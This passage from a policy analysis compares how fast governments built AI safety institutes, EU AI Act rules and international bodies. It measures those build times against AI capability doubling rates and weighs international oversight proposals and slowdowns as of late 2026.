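| A right to examine models | None; of its members, the EU has this power under the AI Act | No, it needs laws or a treaty |
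| Rules for sharing secrets | Each member's discretion | No, it needs an agreement |
| Consequences for a breach | None | No, it needs a treaty |

Even the gaps that money could close would take time. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger American institute allowed 18 months or more to reach full capacity. A secure facility shared by several countries would probably take longer, because they would first have to agree on where to put it and who could enter.

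Independence is harder to secure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, states that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should keep full editorial control. A company should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make their payment depend on their findings. An international inspectorate would need similar protection from governments. The American institute's staff lacked that independence while the White House was stopping them from publishing their reviews.

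Secrecy may be the hardest practical problem. Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to identify what kinds of information they should share. The question was still open in February 2026. The Canadian institute has since argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. That is sensible advice for publishing a report, but inspectors would need to exchange those details, and developers might give an institute less access if they expected it to share what it learned with nine others.

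*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests the smaller step of adopting protocols for sharing data, testing jointly and communicating in an emergency. Members could probably agree on an emergency contact system without a treaty. With one, the EU might have learned of OpenAI's break-out before reading about it in the company's blog post, if another member had known and been free to say so.

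An inspectorate for an agreement between the United States and China would also need China, which isn't a member of the network. Chinese officials would have to accept tests they had no part in designing, or help design new ones. The American government would have to let foreign inspectors examine models that, as recently as September 2026, it did not want British testers to see first.

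## What sped the work up and what stalled it

The quickest institutions built since 2023 took a few months, and the slowest will take more than six years. Most of the quick ones needed little from anyone outside the team building them. The table compares the main cases, with months counted from each announcement.

| Case | Announced | First output | Access | Power to compel | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
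| UK institute | April 2023 | 13 months (test results) | 10 months at most | None | No date set |
| US institute | November 2023 | 12 months (test results) | 11 months at most | None | No date set |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 28 November 2023 (draft rules) | 19 months (code of practice) | 20 months (company information) | 32 months | None for the rules; 10 weeks for the code |
| EU high-risk rules | April 2021 | About 61 months (draft guidelines) | Not yet | 79 months, if the new date holds | 12 to 16 months |
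| Bletchley summit | June 2023 | 5 months | Not its job | Not its job | None |
| International AI safety report | November 2023 | 6 months (interim version) | Not its job | Not its job | None |
| The Network | May 2024 | 6 months | Released models only | None | No date set |
| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | 21 months | Not its job | Not its job | No date set |
| White House testing framework | June 2026 | 2 months, unpublished | Not known | None | None |

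A short build time isn't always an achievement. The Bletchley declaration imposed no obligations, while the EU took 32 months to create a power to fine companies.

### The British and American institutes as a pair

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week, so they offer the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Congress gives the American institute $10 million a year, and its British counterpart's budget is about eight times that, according to ABC News. If the American institute's loan from a government technology fund is included, the British budget is almost six times as large.

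The Americans had much less money than the British but tested an unreleased model almost as quickly, within 11 months against 10, which suggests that funding did not set the pace. They also had very few staff. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted around a dozen in October 2024. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening Japan's own institute, put the number at about 30 for the same year.

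The effect of the difference in funding is easier to see in later results. The UK institute had more than 200 staff in September 2025, including 90 specialists, according to the Cabinet Office. By that December, the institute had tested over 30 models, and it found flaws that developers later fixed.

But the British and American institutes differed in many other ways. The British had a seven-month head start through the Taskforce, and the government elected in 2024 wanted to strengthen their institute. In the US, a new president rejected much of the policy behind the American institute, which lost two directors in quick succession in 2026. However, the American institute was in the country where most frontier developers are based, and it could call on the NSA and the national laboratories.

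The two institutes also didn't develop independently. They tested that first American model together, so the 11 months include some British experience. In 2026 the White House interrupted the British institute's access for reasons unrelated to either budget. A budget's size may also result from political support as much as it causes success. Comparing the institutes therefore gives good evidence that a small team can start quickly, but we can't tell from it how much of the later gap came from money.

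### Seven later institutes

Other governments copied the model within months. By June 2024, people were calling its spread the "Bletchley effect", according to the Carnegie Endowment. The first comparative studies came out that year and had little information to compare. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, left out Australia, Canada and South Korea because they had announced so few details.

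Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They thought that in most countries an institute would do its core work better if it stayed out of regulation. They also reported criticisms that the institutes' focus was too narrow, that they might duplicate the work of standards bodies and of one another, and that closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. When the study came out in October 2024, the US institute had not yet published a test result and South Korea's had not opened.

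Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations among the Japanese institute's activities, but that entry now looks doubtful. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had produced only guides for companies. Japan's National Institute of Informatics had made the safety dataset that the institute shared with other countries under its own name. Taking part in a joint exercise is therefore weak evidence that an institute can test models by itself.

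| Institute | Announced | Opened | Staff or money | First published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | 31 staff in 2026, some with other posts | Comparison of Japanese and American AI guidelines, by October 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, in an existing centre | $37 million for that centre in 2022 | Joint test, November 2024 |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | 8 staff at opening; about 30 planned | Joint test, February 2025 |
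| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Joint test, February 2025 |
| France | By October 2024, as an evaluation centre | January 2025 | Draws on four existing bodies | Joint test, February 2025 |
| India | January 2025 | Not known | At most ₹205 million | None known |
| Australia | November 2025 | By mid-2026 | A$29.9 million | First results due in late 2026 |

The evidence on India is limited. According to the website veda.ng, the institute has no staffed directorate. The site's budget figure is for a wider programme on trusted AI, so the institute may receive less.

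Governments have opened institutes quickly. Japan took two months, South Korea six and Canada seven. Getting access to unreleased models has been harder. Japan's institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but it covers shared methods and exchanges of views. Canada's institute has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, for research and testing. Australia may have moved fastest. Andrew Charlton, the responsible assistant minister, told the AI Safety Forum that its institute was testing frontier models with partners "in its first month of operations", though he didn't say whether developers had already released those models.

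The Cabinet Office groups the institutes by method, and method explains some of these differences. The British and American governments built their own testing teams. The EU and France tied their institutes to law and market rules, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on outside researchers and open-source tools. Canada mainly funds research and never planned to run its own tests, so the absence of Canadian tests is not a delay.

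### What helped

A head of government can get an institute founded quickly. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced one in December 2023, and it existed by February, according to the institute's own account (J-AISI 2025). But 26 months later it still couldn't evaluate a model. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain, though the Cabinet Office's roadmap reaches 60 in its first year and 100 by fiscal 2028. The EU's first code of practice had no single head of government behind it, yet its chairs finished it in just over nine months. A leader's support seems most useful for removing obstacles inside government, as it was for Hogarth, but it doesn't provide people who can test models.

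Public deadlines have a similar weakness, because officials tend to deliver only what they promised by the deadline. South Korea promised in May 2024 to open its institute that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. It opened on 27 November with only eight people, all on loan from a state research institute, the same newspaper reported in *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The British plan to establish the UK institute in law had no deadline, and ministers had still not carried it out after two years.

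A deadline also works poorly when the people who set it don't control the work. The EU wrote the date for its high-risk rules into law, but legislators could not make the standards bodies finish the standards. Australia had more control over its institute, which was due to start in early 2026 (techpartner.news, *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*). In April officials were still holding information sessions about setting it up, so it probably opened a little late.

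Early funding made less difference than one might expect. Canada is another example, alongside the United States. Its government promised C$50 million in April 2024, but the institute's first ten research grants came 14 months later, according to the *Question Period Note* (2025) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Money probably matters more as testing gets harder. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper tests could underestimate a model's cyber abilities, MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded institute might therefore start on time but miss dangerous capabilities.

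The evidence that hiring rules slowed the institutes is mixed. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, criticizes slow federal hiring and a pay ceiling of around $250,000. Slow hiring may well have hurt the US institute, but the ceiling can't explain much of the gap with the UK institute, which has advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, less than $200,000. South Korea had loosened hiring rules for public research institutes by June 2024, making it possible to recruit from outside, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Its institute still opened with borrowed staff.

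Hogarth, too, hired his first team before the UK institute took its recruitment problem to the regulator. Exemption from the usual rules probably helps an institute more with growing and keeping staff than with getting started. Japan's governing party has asked for salaries above civil service levels at the Japanese institute. In the meantime, Japan's Cabinet Office has been asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for a year or two each.

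Existing expertise has the most consistent record of speeding the work up. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, which was testing a model with the British and Americans within six months. France combined four bodies, including LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory that says it had already carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations (LNE, 2025). The joint test France took part in came out ten days after its new institute opened, so the specialists must have done the work before the institute existed. Australia joined two of these joint tests before it had announced an institute. Its new institute works with the national science agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, according to *AI safety science* by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

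The UK Taskforce began with one researcher and no earlier institute to learn from, and took up to ten months to start testing unreleased models. Japan shows that having experts in the country isn't enough. Five research organisations take part in its institute, but the Cabinet Office says it has not managed to direct their work and only uses what they produce.

Narrow tasks also took less time. Bengio's team, which only had to summarise research, finished an interim report in just over six months. The EU's recent ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent went from proposal to application in about a year. The high-risk rules, which cover hiring, policing, medical devices and much else, do not yet apply. But narrowing a task can mean leaving out the hard part. The Network took 20 months to publish its first guide, which still omitted agents.

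### What slowed it

Testers who need a company's consent may have to wait for it, as the British did in spring 2024. Testers did not face this delay when models were openly available. The American institute tested DeepSeek's models without the company's help, and the Network's founders completed their first joint test in about two months.

A law removes the need for developers' consent, but it takes time to pass. The EU took 32 months to acquire its power over model developers, about three times as long as the British or American institute took to test an unreleased model by agreement. It makes sense for a government in a hurry to start with voluntary access and legislate at the same time. The British government arranged voluntary access but did not legislate alongside it.

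A change of government had no consistent effect. The UK institute came through one easily, and in Japan, Takaichi gave a stronger push to an institute that Kishida had founded. The American institute kept testing and signed more agreements under Trump, so the commentary site hey.paris goes too far in arguing that it "collapsed" when the executive changed. But the site is right that depending on the executive's discretion was a weakness. This became obvious in 2026, when the same administration that had kept the institute open stopped it from publishing. A new leader's aims seem to matter more than the change of leader itself, and an institute without a statute is exposed whether or not the leader changes.

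Missing technical standards delayed the EU's high-risk rules but not its rules for general-purpose models, because the chairs of the code of practice could supply a method for those. Of the causes of delay, this one comes closest to being inherent in the work, because no minister could have settled by decree why three institutes got different scores when testing the same model.

The need for consensus slows work mainly when an agreement will place demands on the people negotiating it. Governments could endorse the Bletchley declaration quickly because it didn't require them to change their own rules. Companies will have to build products to the European standards, so they have reason to argue over every clause. The chairs of the code avoided this problem because they could make decisions without consensus.

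The need for consensus may also slow work within a single government. J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies that take part in Japan's institute. The governing party wants the Cabinet Office to share formal control, which would require a change in the law.

Organised opposition is easier to assess, because European companies campaigned against both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models in the same month. The campaign won a delay only for the high-risk rules, where preparations were late. Late preparations may not fully explain the difference, because general-purpose models come from fewer companies and politicians worried about them more. Delays can also happen without a campaign, as the late arrival of the EU's Scientific Panel shows.

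### Work or political choice

In every case, the work itself took some months. A government starting from almost nothing needed about ten months to begin testing unreleased models. Experts needed seven to nine months to write a code of practice. Shared testing methods are still incomplete after more than two years, and nobody has yet shown how to produce standards for high-risk systems quickly. More money might have shortened some of this, but people would still have had to run experiments, find mistakes and read one another's drafts.

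Political choice explains more of the longest delays. EU legislators chose to impose 24 of the 32 months of delay before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, though no technical problem required that exact period. British ministers went two years without introducing the bill they had planned. Nothing about AI testing prevented Japan from spending more in 2024, but it ran its institute with about 30 people until a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the previous year's supplement.

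The high-risk rules belong in both groups, because writing the standards was hard but legislators chose the dates.

It is fairly certain that a government can assemble a testing team within about a year, because Britain and the United States both did so with very different budgets. Existing expertise and narrow tasks probably help, since both recur across quite different institutions. It is much harder to rank the importance of money, a leader's backing and a deadline, because Britain had all three in 2023. The later institutes also learned from the British one, so they are not independent cases, and the build times leave out governments that considered an institute and gave up.

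Japan may provide a better test over the next two years. It already had the prime minister's backing, a group of expert research bodies and an agreement with Anthropic, and now it has money and a plan to hire. The Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for building a test environment first and evaluating models by fiscal 2028. If the institute is examining unreleased models by then, the Cabinet Office was probably right that a shortage of staff and money had held it back. If it has the staff and still can't examine them, the more likely causes are the companies' reluctance to share their models and the institute's lack of control over its partners.

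## Whether this pace would be enough in a rapid AI transition

Britain took about ten months to go from an announcement to having testers examine unreleased models. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much AI changes in ten months. AI could change enormously in that time during a rapid AI transition, a period of a few years or less in which AI capability and its effects change faster than ever before.

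Counting capability doublings converts build times into AI progress. If capability on some measure doubles every D months and an institution takes L months to build, capability doubles L/D times before the institution is ready, growing by a factor of 2^(L/D).

### Months and doublings

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long a model can work unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The timed workers are also new to each project,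 so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a four-month doubling time for METR's earlier chart and reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026. An analysis from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, found tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

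The UK institute's results also imply a rough doubling time. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models could complete rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to half in 2025. That is a little over two doublings, or one every five to ten months, depending on whether the period ends early or late in 2025.

The doubling time may have shortened since then. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR did not express this as a time horizon, but if the same speed-up applied to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months.

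The table uses all three doubling times. Each cell gives the number of doublings, followed by the growth in capability.

| Build | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing of unreleased models | 8 | 1.1 (2 times) | 2 (4 times) | 4 (16 times) |
| First EU code of practice | 9 | 1.3 (2.4 times) | 2.3 (4.8 times) | 4.5 (23 times) |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 63 | 9 (512 times) | 15.8 (55,000 times) | 31.5 (3 billion times) |

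The eight months for the UK institute start in June 2023, when Hogarth arrived and Sunak announced that the companies had promised access. Counting from the April announcement instead gives ten months, or 2.5 doublings at the four-month rate.

Suppose a government starts building a testing institute when the best model has a time horizon of five hours, and the first testers start work eight months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, they will face a model with a horizon of 20 hours, about half a working week. If it doubles every two months, the horizon will be 80 hours. The testers would then need harder tests than they had planned, but a good team could probably write them.

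The AI Act took 63 months. In that time, a five-hour horizon doubling every seven months would grow to more than a year of full-time work. Doubling every four months, it would reach about 140 years of work, and doubling every two months, it would become too large to be meaningful. The actual number of doublings was probably about 12, if the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. The rules for general-purpose models took only 32 months, or eight doublings at the four-month rate.

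An institution only has to be built once, so how quickly it responds to new models may matter more in the long run. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, which is a small part of even a two-month doubling time. But the EU took more than eight months to pass the Omnibus, and fully redrafting a code would take seven to nine months. With a four-month doubling time, each revision would take about two doublings. Testers could therefore keep up with much faster progress than rule-makers could.

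They would still have to keep replacing their tests. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's limit could therefore have been anywhere from most of a day's work to more than a week's. METR's November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

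### Why a doubling of the measure is not a doubling of risk

A model with a time horizon of 20 hours isn't four times as dangerous as one with a horizon of five hours, partly because equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The UK institute's cyber figure can instead understate progress, because a success rate of 50 percent can double only once, however much the models improve.

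The rate of growth seems fairly solid on METR's own tasks. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, success on those tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If real work is the better guide, D is longer than four months and governments have more time. The analysis that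 found tenfold growth also projected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

But risk can also jump while a measure rises smoothly. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may do little damage alone, but may do a great deal once it can carry out the tenth. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of such a jump in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK institute had built, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The timing of that result was hard to predict from the number of doublings before it.

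Risk also depends on who can use a model and whether its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. For a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, this gap may be a more useful measure of the time available than any doubling time. If a closed model gains the ability on the day a government announces a testing institute, anyone may be able to download a similar model before the institute has begun testing.

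### How far the record carries over

Governments built nearly all these institutions without an acute crisis, so they might build faster in one. In June 2026 the American government took two frontier models off the market in an afternoon. In late November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions department offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham thought AI had assisted it. Within about a week he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. Politicians evidently act sooner when they are afraid, but fear may do less to speed up the slower work that follows, such as designing tests and building secure facilities.

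The people who built these institutions also had little help from AI, and future builders should have more. An institute could use AI agents to write code, run tests overnight and compare drafts of a rule. So far, AI seems to help least with designing new evaluations, where a testing institute needs it most. When METR asked models to design some, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. AI is improving quickly enough that this could change within a year. Even then, AI could do little about statutory notice periods or a company's refusal to share a model.

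The record also looks too encouraging for other reasons. The states in the Network were mostly on friendly terms, and each could decide what to contribute. The summit declarations required almost nothing of their signatories, and companies that opened their models to testers could stop at any time. No state or company had to accept an inspection by a rival, give up a lead or stop a profitable project.

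Cooperation became harder once more was at stake. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR an unusual amount of access for an assessment, but their agreement let the company redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed the evidence because the details might help competitors move faster, which is reasonable. But in a pact between rivals, the other side might refuse to rely on conclusions without seeing that evidence.

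A September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), made the same point about voluntary arrangements in general. It welcomed the companies' recent transparency commitments but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

The sample is also small, and many of its institutions share people, models and political sponsors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

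The choice of cases also introduces a bias, because unfinished institutions have no build time to include. The Bletchley declaration took 5 months, the Network's launch 6, British testing 10 and American testing 11, so the median is 8 months. But ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks, and British ministers had a plan by November 2024 to put the UK institute on a statutory footing. By December 2026, about 30 and 25 months later, governments had done neither. Adding these two cases raises the median to 10.5 months, regardless of when or whether they are finished. More such cases would raise it further, but unfinished projects are harder to find because governments rarely announce that they have given up.

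Since 2023, no two rival states have built a body to check each other's frontier models, so there is no record of how long it takes to build the institution that a rapid transition might most require. The times for testing institutes and treaties among friendly states are best treated as lower limits on how long such a body would take.

### Two deadlines in 2027

Two leaders made proposals in November 2026 that will test these estimates. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by calling for a global framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wanted help for countries that could not implement these alone.

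Accounts of the deadline differ. allAfrica quotes Guterres asking governments to "begin discussions", which they could do in a week. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

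Burnham's proposal came with a warning from his government's AI Security Institute, whose directors sent him a letter on 29 November. It was published the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham read parts of it aloud at a parliamentary hearing, transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain", but thought that if development continued on its present path, AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations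 and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter is some evidence for building institutions early. An institute that had existed for three years could brief a prime minister who had been in office since July, and he changed his public position within a day. A government without such an institute would have depended on the companies' accounts.

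Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles: people must be able to control AI, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good. At the hearing, Burnham suggested that those experts might work inside the companies. The UK institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Britain's own leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

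Both deadlines fall about 12 months after the proposals. The table applies the pace of earlier cases to work that starts in November 2026.

| Step | Earlier case | Months it took | Date at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Bletchley summit | 5 | April 2027 |
| Access to unreleased models, by agreement | British and American institutes | 10 to 11 | September to October 2027 |
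| Terms for a new UN body | UN scientific panel | 11 | October 2027 |
| Members of that body appointed | UN scientific panel | 17 | April 2028 |
| First publication by that body | UN scientific panel | 21 | August 2028 |
| Power to compel companies | EU rules for general-purpose models | 32 | July 2029 |

The framework Guterres called for is on the first rung of the ladder, announcement. By November 2027 governments could plausibly agree a text and reach the second rung by giving an oversight body a formal mandate, but they would probably not yet have appointed anyone to it. The UN could save time by giving the work to its existing scientific panel, which already publishes. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council governments should use the panel to build cooperation, including on common methods for verifying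 risks. But the panel's job is to supply evidence, and it would need a new mandate to inspect models.

Burnham's task is easier if he wants only a declaration. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, after 12 months of preparation, so a general text by November 2027 is realistic. Once a text exists, more countries can sign it quickly. Six countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November, and two weeks later President Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed, allAfrica reported.

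The compact could also reach the fourth rung, published output, because one institute can draft standards much faster than ten can agree on them. The Network took 20 months to publish a guide to the simpler kinds of test. Access, the fifth rung, is realistic only for countries whose own institutes already have agreements with developers or can get them in time. Burnham has offered to share the UK institute's expertise with other countries, but he can't give them access to American companies' models without those companies' consent.

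Neither proposal can reach the sixth rung, power to compel, unless governments move far faster than the EU did. Burnham's announcement gives the UK institute no new power over developers. He asked companies to be transparent and offered to help them with independent evaluation. At the EU's pace, even a government that began drafting a law in November 2026 would not gain enforceable powers until mid-2029, though leaving out the waiting period could save up to two years.

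If the time horizon doubles every four months, the best model in November 2027 will have a horizon eight times as long as when the two men spoke. If it doubles every two months, the horizon will be 64 times as long. A compact that names particular tests or capability levels could be out of date by the time it is signed. One that gives inspectors access and lets them choose the tests would last longer, but governments and companies have been much slower to agree to that.

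### Slowing AI to give institutions time

The number of doublings during a build depends on the ratio of L to D, so slowing AI helps as much as building faster. If developers lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, the UK institute's first eight months would span one doubling instead of two. The slowest institutions would gain most. The 32 months the EU took over its model rules would span four doublings instead of eight, and no government has shown that it could halve that time by working harder.

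More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier development if risks outpaced oversight, according to Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed.

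Anthropic has tried slowing down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

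The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if the effects of repeated delays added up, gaining one month would take about twelve of them. A small effect is unsurprising when one company delays one part of its work and its competitors don't. The delay may do some good if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix security problems, but it gives governments almost no extra time.

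To give governance institutions enough time, a slowdown would have to cover all the leading developers, and each would want proof that the others had slowed down. In September, Guterres said that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But verification requires inspectors, access and rules for sharing secrets, and governments have been slowest to build the institutions that provide these. Slowing AI is therefore only partly an alternative to building institutions quickly, since a lasting slowdown needs some of the same institutions first.

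The United States might be able to start alone, since most of the leading developers are under its jurisdiction. It has shown that it can withdraw a model within hours, although stopping a release is easier than checking what a company trains in private. On the UK institute's cyber measure, the leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. If American companies stopped completely and others continued at the same speed, open models would match today's closed ones in roughly that time. Governments could agree on a declaration in that time, but judging by their past record, they would not yet have a new testing institute operating.
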